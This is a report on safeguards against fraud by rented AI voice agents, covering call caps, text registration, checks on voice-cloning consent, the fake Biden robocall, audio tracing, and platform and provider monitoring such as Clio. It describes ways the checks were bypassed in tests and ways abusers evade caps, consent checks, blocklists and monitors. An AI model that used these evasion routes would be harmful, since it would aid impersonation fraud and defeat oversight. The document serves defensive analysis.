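On Bland, a customer can move from 100 calls a day to 5,000 by paying $499. Under the same assumptions, a fraud ring would earn back that fee and the calling charges within the first hour. The payment shows that the customer has money, or somebody else's card, but not what the calls are for.

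Telnyx comes closest to using graded access as a safeguard. A trial customer can call only one verified number. A paying customer who hasn't been verified can call other people, but Telnyx caps the calls and plays a warning before any machine-generated speech, telling the listener that the call is automated and giving an address for reporting abuse. The warning spoils an impersonation of a bank and should raise the share of calls that lead to complaints. Telnyx lists neither the warning nor the caps for verified customers. MarioCop paid in bitcoin, which only verified customers can do. Under the limits for unverified customers, MarioCop's two accounts could have placed at most 400 calls over the two days, instead of 1,797.

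Telnyx raises the limits on verified accounts, which makes them worth buying. A listing on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, offers to create one for the buyer. The seller may only be helping honest firms with paperwork, but if the documents are in the seller's name, Telnyx has raised the limits for a buyer it hasn't checked.

### Registration of business texts in the United States

Business texting has the most developed system of graded access. A company that sends automated texts from an ordinary US phone number has to register itself and the purpose of its messages, and it receives a score that helps determine how many it can send. The industry calls this system 10DLC, for "10-digit long code", meaning a normal phone number. It would apply to a rented agent that texts customers, but not to one that calls them.

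According to an NPR report from Michigan Public (2025), phone companies first tried blocking suspicious traffic, but abusers kept getting new numbers and the filters stopped legitimate messages. The Campaign Registry, a central record of businesses that send text messages, followed in 2020. According to Telnyx's *What is 10DLC*, reviewers began checking every new campaign by hand in January 2023, and carriers have blocked all unregistered traffic since February 2025.

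#### From registration to a sending limit

Suppose an American heating company wants to text its customers about their yearly heating check. It first registers its *brand*, meaning the company itself, through its messaging provider. The registry compares the company's legal name, address and tax number with several databases. Deutsche Telekom's *The Campaign Registry* lists a fee of $4 for each attempt. The company then registers a *campaign*, which describes what it will send.

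To get a higher limit, a company can pay an outside firm to vet its brand, which costs $40 according to Deutsche Telekom's *10 DLC Brand Vetting Overview*. The firm analyses the company's details and returns a score from 0 to 100. A good score usually raises the limit, but AWS's *10DLC brand vetting form* (2026) warns that this isn't guaranteed.

Each carrier uses the results differently. AT&T assigns the campaign to a class with its own sending speed, while T-Mobile gives the brand between 2,000 and 200,000 messages a day, according to OpenMarket's *How Vetting Works*. Verizon relies on filtering and publishes no limit, according to AWS's *United States 10DLC registration*. Since March 2026, Twilio (2026) has also tied the speed of picture messages to the score. Most types of campaign can send each major carrier up to 40 picture messages a second if the score is at least 75, and up to 20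 if it is between 50 and 74. Sole traders without a tax number get no score and can send one text a second from one number, according to HighLevel's *Message Throughput (MPS) and Trust Scores for A2P 10DLC in the US*.

The score mainly measures how established a company is. AT&T automatically puts members of the Russell 3000, an index of the largest listed US companies, in its top classes, according to Vonage's *Throughput Limits for A2P 10 DLC Numbers*. Marketingplex's *Trust Scores for A2P 10DLC in the US* says that scores don't change automatically over time, so three years of responsible texting doesn't automatically raise a small firm's score, and complaints don't automatically lower a bad sender's. A customer's access therefore depends mostly on paperwork, and little on the clean record that graded access is meant to reward.

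T-Mobile's daily message cap is tied to the sender's tax number. Twilio's *US A2P 10DLC* explains that the cap covers every messaging platform where the brand has registered. A sender therefore can't get around it by opening accounts on more platforms. Voice-agent platforms have no shared cap like this, so a customer that reaches its limit at Retell AI can open an account at Vapi and start again.

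#### What registration did to spam

Registration probably made this one route less attractive to spammers, but there is no good measure of its effect on spam as a whole. Leggin (2025), testifying to Congress for the wireless industry, said that carriers blocked more than 55 billion scam and spam texts in 2024. That figure doesn't show how many texts reached people or how much registration contributed. Americans reported $470 million in losses from text scams to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, more than five times the 2020 figure. Most of that rise came before the complete block on unregistered traffic, so it is better evidence about the slow start than about the finished system.

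*Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the carriers' measures may have blocked abusers from business messaging but pushed them towards person-to-person messaging, which carriers don't monitor in the same way. *Telechain* (2022) describes a similar shift in India, where dishonest telemarketers registered small sham companies for 10,000 rupees (about $133) to get numbers from the national registry. They then sent their advertisements from personal phones, imitating private messages, which cost an eighth as much as business ones.

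Senders can also try to avoid registration. After the November 2024 election, racist texts about plantations reached people across the United States. Michigan Public reports that the senders hadn't registered their campaigns and had chosen wording that several companies' filters missed. The block on unregistered traffic, which began three months later, should make a similar campaign harder to carry out.

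Fraudsters can impersonate a company within the system, because its legal name, address and tax number are often easy to find. The Campaign Registry responded by adding a check in which somebody has to confirm the registration by email. From August 2025, the check applied to all publicly traded brands and to new nonprofits, according to Zoho's *Attention*. That list did not include small private companies, whose identities fraudsters might also use.

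Daily message caps limit the harm a sham brand can do before anyone traces its messages, for example if it can send only 2,000 messages a day to T-Mobile's customers instead of 200,000. Alan Quayle's *Was the FCC Lied To* (2024) dismisses registration as a money-making scheme that at best helps to trace a bad message afterwards. That was a fair criticism of a tax-number check, but it undervalues the caps.

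### Services that require an approved use

Text registration mostly controls quantity. Some AI companies also withhold particular abilities until they have approved what a customer wants to do with them.

Microsoft restricts access to custom voice, a service that builds a synthetic version of a particular speaker. A company has to apply, normally through a Microsoft account team, and choose its purpose from a list that includes virtual assistants, education and automated phone lines. Approval covers only that purpose. Microsoft's ready-made voices don't need this approval, so a business building an ordinary reminder agent can start without it, as can a fraudster who doesn't need to sound like a particular person.

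In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced similar programs for models that are good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Companies that defend computer systems need much the same help as criminals who attack them, and a provider often can't tell from a single request which of the two is asking. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April and then a separate Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

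| Program | Who qualifies | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Cyber | People who verify their identity; companies that request access for a team | Security work that automatic safeguards might otherwise block |
| OpenAI, higher level of the same program | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse software without its source code |
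| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software | Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals with a legitimate purpose | Work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) that safeguards on Claude Opus 4.7 might block |

The companies check customers more strictly as the danger rises. They may accept proof of identity for ordinary security work, but they initially gave their most capable models to organisations they had chosen or vetted. OpenAI also warned that customers with zero data retention might face limits on its more permissive models, because it would not see how they used them.

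Voice platforms could copy that condition. They could require an operator to get approval, and to let the platform keep the transcripts, if its agent will ask for bank details or call people who have never dealt with the business. A boiler firm whose agent only confirms appointments could skip the extra review. The FCC has similarly proposed demanding more information from high-volume callers, but a rule based on call volume could miss an agent that commits a serious fraud with very few calls.

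### Patient abusers and impatient customers

Criminals can get around limits that rise with an account's age by opening an account, leaving it idle for two months and coming back to a higher cap. Platforms can make this harder by basing the cap on the number of complaint-free calls instead of age, although criminals could build up a good record by calling phones they control. Once the cap has risen, the earlier restriction no longer helps, because an account with 20 lines can place 6,800 calls in 17 hours however old it is.

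Matching the limit to the customer's stated need as well as its record would be safer. The boiler firm calls 2,000 people a year, or about eight each working day, and has no obvious use for 20 lines however long it has been a good customer. A lower limit would also restrict what a thief could do with the firm's password. It wouldn't stop an abuser from spreading work over many accounts, since 20 accounts with one line each have the same capacity as one account with 20 lines.

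These limits delay honest customers. At 100 calls a day, the boiler firm would need 20 days to reach all 2,000 customers, which is tolerable for a yearly check but would be too slow for a pharmacy recalling a medicine. Reviews add further delays. According to an answer based on users' reports in *Account on Hold because of High Volume Calls*, a thread on Retell AI's community forum, the company usually releases a held account one or two business days after receiving the right documents. The advice in another thread, *KYC Verification Failed*, is to allow one to two weeks for verification. Twilio says that registering for business texts takes days through its direct connections and weeks through intermediaries.

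A platform that imposes such limits can lose business to one that doesn't. In January 2026, HighLevel allowed each business location one AI call a minute and 100 a day, and checked that the person being called had agreed to AI calls. In *Please Remove unnesscary restrictions on OUTBOUND Voice AI Calling*, a customer named Ndaya told HighLevel that competitors were taking its market share and that 100 calls a day made no sense for a call centre. Another customer in the same discussion asked it to drop the consent check, pointing out that Retell AI and Vapi didn't require one.

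By June, HighLevel's *Voice AI Outbound Calling* listed limits of ten calls a minute and 1,000 a day, and the company no longer checked consent. It kept identity verification and an automatic pause for locations that exceed its abuse thresholds. The complaints don't prove why HighLevel changed its rules. Under the new limits, an abusive location that went unnoticed for three days could place 3,000 calls, up from 300 under the January limits.

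## Checking the right to clone a voice, and tracing cloned audio

Limits on volume do little against a fraud that needs only a few calls, and a caller who sounds just like someone's grandson may need only one. In letters to voice companies, Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) described a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate a relative who needed bail money.

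Checks on cloning protect against only some phone fraud, because an agent posing as a bank employee can use any ready-made voice. Distress scams were a tiny part of the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, but they could grow as cloning gets cheaper.

### How software copies a voice

A speech model learns how voices differ from recordings of many people. To clone a new voice, the software typically turns a short sample into a list of numbers, called a *speaker embedding*, that captures qualities such as pitch and accent. The model can then generate speech from any text in a voice that matches those numbers. Speechify accepts samples of 5 to 60 seconds, and xAI accepts up to 120 seconds for its Grok voices. ElevenLabs offers a quick version, called instant cloning, and professional cloning, which adjusts the model itself using a longer recording and produces a closer copy.

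An agent platform may never receive the voice sample used to make a clone. If an operator clones a voice in its own ElevenLabs account and connects that account to Vapi, Vapi gets a code that identifies the voice, but the code doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. The voice provider therefore has to check for consent, unless the agent platform accepts only voices that it has verified itself.

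### What a platform can ask for

Suppose the boiler firm wants its agent to sound like its receptionist, who has agreed, and a fraudster wants to clone the voice of somebody's grandson from a TikTok video. Each uploads a 30-second clip.

The simplest check is a box the customer ticks to confirm they have permission to clone the voice. PlayHT's version, quoted in Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, had the customer confirm they had "all the necessary rights or consents". Honest customers and determined fraudsters will both tick the box, so it screens out neither.

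A spoken consent phrase is much stronger. The platform shows a sentence, the speaker records it, and the software checks that the words are right and the voice matches the sample. The receptionist can do this in a minute, but the fraudster's video shows the grandson talking about football, not reading the consent sentence. Microsoft requires a statement that names both the speaker and the company that will use the voice, so a recording made for one company wouldn't be valid for another.

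Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends adding a sentence the speaker has never said before and taking the audio straight from a microphone so that nobody can upload an edited recording. It concedes that a fraudster could still generate the sentence with another company's software.

Voice matching also produces errors. The software accepts a pair of recordings if their embeddings are similar enough, so a stricter threshold stops more impostors but refuses more honest people. On VoxCeleb, a standard test built from YouTube interviews, the widely used 2020 system ECAPA-TDNN wrongly accepted about 0.9% of mismatched pairs and wrongly rejected about 0.9% of matching ones. At that rate, a platform would refuse about 9 of every 1,000 honest customers on the first try. A bad microphone or a cold could make the real rate higher, and the voice companies don't appear to publish their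 error rates.

Some honest users can't pass a check that requires reading out a new sentence, because they have lost the ability to speak. ElevenLabs promotes its technology as a way to give these people a voice back. A platform that wants to serve them needs an exception, which a fraudster could also try to use.

The third check compares each sample with a list of well-known voices and refuses any that match. It can stop a clone of a president even if the customer lies about consent. It doesn't protect the grandson, because he isn't on the list, and it can wrongly refuse an impressionist or an ordinary person who sounds like a politician.

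Finally, an employee can review the request. OpenAI limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales team. ElevenLabs' *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?* says a person must verify a professional clone before its owner can share it publicly. Unlike a voice-matching program, a reviewer can ask why a heating company needs a senator's voice. But small customers with harmless projects may have to wait or may never hear back. Refusal rates don't seem to be available for human review either.

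### The Consumer Reports test

The best-known comparison of these checks is Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, from March 2025. The American consumer organisation chose six free or cheap products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice on each of them, using publicly available audio.

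Brookman (2025) told the Senate in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that researchers had easily cloned voices on ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which had no technical way to confirm consent and only asked the researchers to tick a box or give a similar assurance.

Descript required a recorded consent statement. Consumer Reports pointed out that somebody could fake the statement with another cloning tool, according to IT Brew (2025). Resemble AI required the first clone to come from audio recorded in real time, so the researchers played a recording of their colleague. That worked, but the clone wasn't convincing.

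A fraudster could get around Descript's check by cloning the grandson's voice on a competing service that asks only for a ticked box, then having that clone read Descript's statement. But someone who already has a usable clone has little reason to make a second one on Descript. A strong consent check at one company therefore mainly keeps that company's service from being used in the fraud, and it protects the grandson only if the other companies have one too.

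Four companies, Descript, Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked for no more than a name or an email address. Descript had the best consent check, but it would have known very little about a customer who got past it. According to NBC Miami, ElevenLabs charged $5 for a custom clone and Resemble AI charged $1, which at least produces a payment record.

The test shows that a stranger could clone an ordinary person's voice on most of these products. It doesn't measure how often the two stronger checks fail, because the researchers didn't make repeated attempts with many voices. It also didn't cover blocks on cloning public figures, because the colleague wasn't one.

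According to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*, ElevenLabs replied that it already screened customers, used a spoken test called a voice CAPTCHA, and blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures under its "no-go voices" policy. These measures had not stopped the researchers from cloning their colleague's voice. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards", and Speechify didn't answer Consumer Reports' questions. More than 75,000 people later backed a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate such companies, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

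### What has changed since

Speechify has added a script to its cloning page for users to read aloud, which looks like a consent phrase. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, tested the page with law students from UCLA and found that the software accepted a recording of something else. Users could also skip the reading by uploading a file. The only other safeguard was a box to tick and a space for a name, which accepted any name. In July the group asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate the company.

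The testers cloned President Biden's voice from one of his speeches and had the clone repeat the message that New Hampshire voters had received in 2024. Speechify also voiced scripts about an unpaid parcel fee, a tax problem and a grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. According to the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), cloning starts at $19 a month, billed annually, but a customer can then use the cloned voice in Speechify's free product.

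The complaint gives one side of a case, and its legal claims are unproven. Its test results are more persuasive because an investigator could repeat them in an afternoon. A consent script that nobody checks may be worse than a simple checkbox, because it suggests to others that somebody has verified consent.

The following rules apply now. ElevenLabs' come from ElevenLabs' *Safety* and its help pages.

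| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Who can clone |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, instant | None listed on its safety page; it blocks celebrities and other high-risk voices | Customers who pass its sign-up checks |
| ElevenLabs, professional | Technical verification; customers may clone only their own voice | Customers who pass the verification |
| OpenAI | A consent recording, separate from the voice sample | Eligible customers, through the sales team |
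| Microsoft | A spoken statement naming the speaker and the company | Approved customers |
| Speechify Studio | A ticked box and a script that the software doesn't check | Paying customers |

ElevenLabs doesn't let customers make a professional clone of someone else's voice, even with consent, so the boiler firm can't make one of the receptionist's voice. The firm could use an instant clone instead, which is easier for both the firm and the fraudster.

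ElevenLabs admits that its safeguards sometimes block honest users and miss dishonest ones, but gives no figures. Hassan's letter of April 2026 asked how many attempts to clone a blocked voice the company had detected, how many had succeeded anyway, and what share it stopped in real time. The answers would show whether the block has improved since 2024, when *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that 404 Media had bypassed it in its own tests.

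### The fake Biden robocall

ElevenLabs had introduced that block because of one robocall campaign. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November instead of voting on Tuesday. The caller ID showed the number of a well-known local Democrat who had nothing to do with the call.

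Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the campaign and paid Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, to make the recording. Carpenter used ElevenLabs and told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. Two calling companies, Voice Broadcasting Corporation and Life Corporation, sent out the message. Free Speech For People, which represented voters in a later lawsuit, names both companies along with Lingo Telecom, which put the calls onto the public network and signed them with an A, the highest attestation.

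| Company | What it had | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A sample of Biden's voice and the text to be spoken | Whether the voice belonged to a well-known politician, and whether he had consented |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | The finished recording, the list of people to call and the number to display | Whether Biden's campaign had approved the message, and whether Kramer could use the number |
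| Lingo | The number displayed and the company sending the calls | Whether Life Corporation's customer could use the number |

The calling companies were in the best position to stop the calls. They could have played the recording before sending it, and a message in the president's voice telling his own party's voters to stay at home should have raised questions. They could also have called the displayed number and reached its owner, who could have told them she knew nothing about the calls.

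ElevenLabs could have stopped this clone by recognising the voice, but Carpenter could then have tried another product. A filter for common scam phrases would probably have missed the script, which didn't ask for money or passwords.

Lingo couldn't hear the message, and grading the calls accurately might not have stopped them, since telephone companies also deliver calls graded B or C. But if Lingo had asked Life Corporation for proof that its customer was allowed to use the number, Life Corporation could not have provided it.

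#### How the cases ended

Kramer admitted he was behind the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party hadn't approved its date, and that the message never gave Biden's name. A jury acquitted him in June 2025, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports.

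The FCC had already fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 over the false number. He refuses to pay, so the government would have to sue him to collect.

The League of Women Voters and three individual voters sued Kramer and the companies that carried the calls. Life Corporation and Voice Broadcasting settled with a *Consent Judgment* (2025), which covered claims under the Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and state election law. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge ruled against him by default in November 2025 and ordered him to pay the three voters $22,500. He told reporters he wouldn't pay that either, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

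Lingo settled with the FCC in August 2024 for $1 million, half of what the agency had proposed, payable in four instalments. Baker Botts, a law firm, summarises the other terms. Lingo must:

- appoint a compliance officer, write a manual on the call-signing rules and train its staff;
- confirm the numbers and caller ID details that customers and upstream providers use;
- refuse cryptocurrency, gift cards and cash as payment for carrying calls;
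- report any breach within 15 days, and file a yearly report for three years.

The second term addresses what went wrong, which is that Lingo had relied on Life Corporation to know its own customers, much as Vapi relies on Twilio. Lingo, the telephone company, agreed to pay $1 million. ElevenLabs, which made the voice possible, faced no penalty in these cases because neither the FCC nor the League took action against it.

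### Tracing a recording back to its maker

The Biden audio also shows that experts can sometimes quickly identify the software behind a fake. *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (Szabo, 2024) reports that Pindrop, a voice security company, compared the recording with samples from more than 120 speech generators and named ElevenLabs with over 99% confidence. Carpenter's account later confirmed the match. The 99% was the software's confidence about one recording and doesn't measure its accuracy on others.

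After learning which company made the audio, investigators still have to find the account used to make it. They can use four kinds of evidence, but not all of them survive transmission over a phone call.

**Generation logs** are the most useful way to trace cloned audio. If a voice provider records the text of each request with the time, voice and account, it can search for words that a victim remembers or recorded, even if the sound quality is poor. Under zero data retention, it would have no such logs to search. TweakTown reported that ElevenLabs said, early in the life of its cloning tool, that it had always been able to trace generated audio.

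**Watermarks** are patterns that the software adds to the sound, too faint for listeners to notice but detectable by a detector that knows the pattern. Phone calls tend to damage them. An ordinary landline keeps only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, and mobile networks compress speech by discarding detail that listeners won't miss, which can include the watermark. In *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Wen and colleagues tested nine watermarking methods against a wide range of distortions and found that none survived all of them.

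**Signed metadata** is a record of where a file came from, attached to the file and protected by a cryptographic signature. ElevenLabs uses the C2PA standard for this. Signed metadata can help a newspaper check a clip that arrives by email, but it can't help on an ordinary phone call, because the network transmits only the sound. Saving the clip in another format can also remove the record.

**Classifiers** detect traces that speech generators leave in audio, so they don't need the maker's cooperation. ElevenLabs offers the public a classifier that recognises its own output. The best-known measurements over telephone lines come from ASVspoof, a series of research competitions. In 2021 the organisers sent real and synthetic speech through telephone and internet calling systems. The best entry had an *equal error rate* of 1.32%, meaning that, at one setting, it missed 1.32% of the fakes and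 wrongly flagged 1.32% of the real voices. The organisers' own comparison systems had equal error rates of about 9% to 19%.

Newer voices are harder to detect. The 2024 competition used more recent generators and several kinds of compression, some at telephone quality. The best error rate was about 2.6% for teams that could use outside training data and 8.6% for those that couldn't. These results are two years old and don't isolate the effect of telephone compression. Teams also tune their systems to the competition task, so a detector may do worse on a newly released voice.

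Even the 2021 result would mean many false alarms for a telephone company scanning every call. If 100 of 100,000 calls used cloned voices, the classifier would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 1,300 real people, so only 1 in 14 flagged calls would be a clone. A classifier is more useful to an investigator checking a recording that somebody has already reported. The agent platform doesn't need one for its own calls because it knows that its agents are synthetic.

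#### From the account to the person

In the Biden case, logs that correctly identified the account would have led to Carpenter, who made the recording, and not to Kramer, who ordered it. The telephone records formed a separate trail, which also covered only part of the scheme. By 6 February they had led New Hampshire's attorney general to Life Corporation, whose customer records could show who had paid for the calls.

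An account with false details or a stolen password reveals even less, and some accounts belong to a go-between. Tracing the ElevenLabs voices that p1bot supplied to scam callers would have led to p1bot rather than to the callers. Consumer Reports recommends that cloning companies collect credit card details along with each customer's name and email address. That would make most accounts easier to trace. It would have helped identify somebody like Carpenter, who had no obvious reason to hide, but it would do less against a criminal with a stolen card.

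### Voices that no platform controls

The consent checks all depend on the fraudster using a company's cloning service. A fraudster who runs an open-weight voice model avoids the consent phrase, the list of blocked voices and the logging. Hassan's letter quotes researchers at the security company NCC Group, who found in 2025 that real-time voice cloning was within reach of people with "even limited technical and financial means".

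Resemble AI, which did better than most in the Consumer Reports test, publishes such a model itself, called Chatterbox. It adds a watermark by default, but the code is public and a user can remove that step, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a voice is real.

Open models weaken the case for cloning checks but don't remove it. Carpenter needed $1 and 20 minutes, and many people who would do that wouldn't set up a model on their own computer. An organised fraud ring would set one up, and could then connect the cloned voice to a rented agent if the platform accepts voices made elsewhere. The agent platform would then have no sample to check and no consent recording to ask for, but it could still read the agent's instructions and listen to what it says.

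## Monitoring what rented agents say and do

An agent platform can check an operator's agent at five points: when the operator writes the instructions, when the operator uploads the contact list, while the agent is talking, when the agent uses other software, and afterwards, using the stored transcripts. An early check can prevent more harm but is based on less evidence. The costs in the table are rough estimates.

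| Where the platform looks | Method | Delay | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A language model scores them and staff read the doubtful ones | Seconds to a day, before the first call | Cents for the model; minutes of staff time | Later edits; instructions on the operator's own server |
| Contact list | Software compares it with do-not-call lists and the customer's stated business | Seconds, before the first call | Very little | Whether the people agreed to the calls |
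| Live conversation | The model refuses, or a classifier steers or ends the call | Seconds | Extra computing on every call | Lies that sound like ordinary business |
| The agent's tools | Rules limit what the agent can send, save or transfer | None, if the rule blocks the action | Very little after somebody writes the rules | What the operator does with the data afterwards |
| Stored transcripts | A model summarises them and staff read a sample | Hours to days | A fraction of a cent per call, plus staff time | Calls the platform doesn't store |

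### Reading the instructions and the contact list

An agent's instructions take little work to check because one page of text governs thousands of calls. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar effort using GPTracker, a tool that collected more than 750,000 custom GPTs, which are chatbots that people set up with their own instructions and list in OpenAI's store. The tool held automated conversations with the chatbots, a language model scored the results, and people checked the scores. The checks revealed thousands of chatbots that broke the store's rules. An agent platform's job is easier because it can read the instructions directly.

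The same script can be harmless or criminal depending on who uses it. Suppose an agent says it is calling from a bank's fraud department, reads out a card payment of $840, asks whether the person made it, and offers to block the card. Real banks make calls like this every day, which is why a fraudster would copy the wording. A model that reads only the script can't distinguish the two callers, so it has to stop both or neither.

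The platform can settle most of these cases by checking the account record. The script is unremarkable if the account belongs to a bank, but alarming if it belongs to Harrow Vale Heating. Software can pick out every company name in the instructions and compare it with the customer's verified name, email domain and stated purpose. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because banks hire outside call centres, so the platform can contact the bank through its public website and ask whether it hired the customer.

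The comparison has to cover the words the agent will speak. Voice platforms let operators leave blanks in a script for details such as a name or an appointment time, and an operator could fill one with the bank's name. An operator that connects its own language model, as Vapi allows, may never show the platform any instructions.

The contact list can also be inconsistent with what the customer has said about its business. A boiler firm with 2,000 customers in one county has no reason to upload 200,000 numbers from across the country. A high share of dead numbers is another warning sign, since most of a firm's own customers have working numbers.

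### Watching the call and the agent's tools

The language model may refuse to take part in a fraud, at no extra cost to the platform. But refusals alone have proved insufficient, and Anthropic says no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

Companies therefore add classifiers, programs that score a conversation for particular kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once on live traffic, each for a different violation. If one detects a likely attempt to generate spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's next reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops Claude from replying at all. A voice platform could use the same approach to stop an agent from asking for card numbers, or to end the call.

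On a phone call, the classifier has to decide quickly. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) describes earlier research that found a trade-off between the accuracy of scam warnings and how soon they arrive, and lists missed scams as a known weakness of language models in this role. A fake bank may sound identical to a real one for the first minute, and if the classifier waits until the agent asks for a security code, the victim may read it out before the warning arrives.

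High test scores can overstate how well a scam detector will work on a platform. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a Korean language model with extra training on scam calls scored 0.98 out of 1 for scam detection, 13% above GPT-4o. But a platform's traffic contains far fewer scams than a typical test set, and its fraudsters can rewrite a script that keeps getting caught.

Having a second language model read everything the first one writes is slow and expensive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method at the AI company Reflection AI. The detector reads the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each piece of text. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the detector caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a test, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.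 Running the detector on one extra graphics processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%.

The test covered computer attacks, so phone fraud might give different results. Only the company that runs a model can read its activations, so an agent platform that rents GPT or Claude can't use this method. The model provider could, but it often doesn't know who the operator is and so couldn't tell a bank from someone impersonating one.

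How an agent uses its tools is evidence that depends less on wording than what it says. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that an agent with excessive privileges, such as permission to change a database or post anywhere, can spread harm very quickly. An agent that books boiler checks needs access to a calendar. If it also texts links to a website registered last week, saves six-digit codes, or transfers people to a prepaid mobile, the platform has good reason to stop it, even if the conversation is polite.

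A platform can block a tool without closing the account. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it added an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. But tool rules won't catch every fraud, because an operator can read a victim's security code in the transcript.

### The CERT note on voice-agent platforms

The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued a note about voice agents on 24 November 2025, titled *Lack of Sufficient Guardrails Lead to Excessive Agency*. In it, Kriplani (2025) says that Retell AI gave its agents too much freedom and too few guardrails, which filter what enters and leaves the language model. An attacker with little money or technical skill could therefore use public information and some instructions to produce large numbers of fake calls.

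CERT notified Retell AI on 29 August 2025, and Bland AI, Lindy, Synthflow AI and Vapi AI in late September. None of the five supplied a statement. CERT lists the status of all five as "unknown", so its note doesn't establish that the other four had the same weakness as Retell AI. CERT has not revised the note since publishing it, and there appears to have been no public reply or fix. It is unclear whether Retell AI's ID checks or its code for detected scams were a response to CERT.

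Kriplani doesn't report how many malicious scripts the researcher tried or how often the agents cooperated, so the note can't show whether one platform is safer than another. It also treats the problem as a software flaw, though it is partly a decision about whom to serve. A filter strict enough to stop every fake bank call would also stop the real ones. The recommendation to have a person approve high-risk or high-volume tasks is more practical, because that person can look at the script and the customer's records together.

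### How model providers monitor large traffic

Model providers have published more about their monitoring than voice platforms have. They have to automate most of this monitoring. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

#### Summaries of summaries

Some abuse can't be seen in a single interaction. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The person could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

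Anthropic uses a language model to condense each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), recording what the user wanted and any real-world result. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one account, and writes a report describing the activity, rating the possible harm and citing typical interactions. If the report looks worrying, staff read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, so they don't depend entirely on the model's choice of evidence.

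Anthropic's staff compared the individual summaries with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The account reports are harder to test, and Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable without giving a figure. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which nobody had listed as a harm to detect.

This method would help detect the boiler firm that frightens people with false warranty claims. In a single transcript, an agent telling a customer that their warranty has lapsed sounds normal. A report on 600 calls would show that the agent told everyone this, including people who said they didn't own a boiler.

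#### Grouping similar conversations

Anthropic's other system, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), looks for patterns across many users. A language model writes a short description of each conversation. Software turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations with similar numbers. The model titles and summarizes each group, and arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

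In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a voice platform could process 216,000 calls for about $105. A 30-line account can place up to that many calls in ten days.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, the system leaves out private details and discards groups that contain too few accounts. These protections may be incomplete, since *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from Clio's output. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops some of the protections and lets a small number of authorised staff link results to individual accounts. Such investigations have uncovered people reselling access to Claude without permission.

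Anthropic also used Clio to find errors in its classifiers. They had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful, but flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of role-plays with sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends and isn't suited to finding rare events. A fraudster who makes 50 calls in a cloned voice could easily go unnoticed among millions of conversations. Anthropic doesn't automatically penalise accounts on the basis of Clio's groups alone.

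#### Monitoring on Amazon's cloud

AWS's Bedrock service monitors some models much more closely than others. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. If AWS suspects a violation, it may email the account holder to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't answer.

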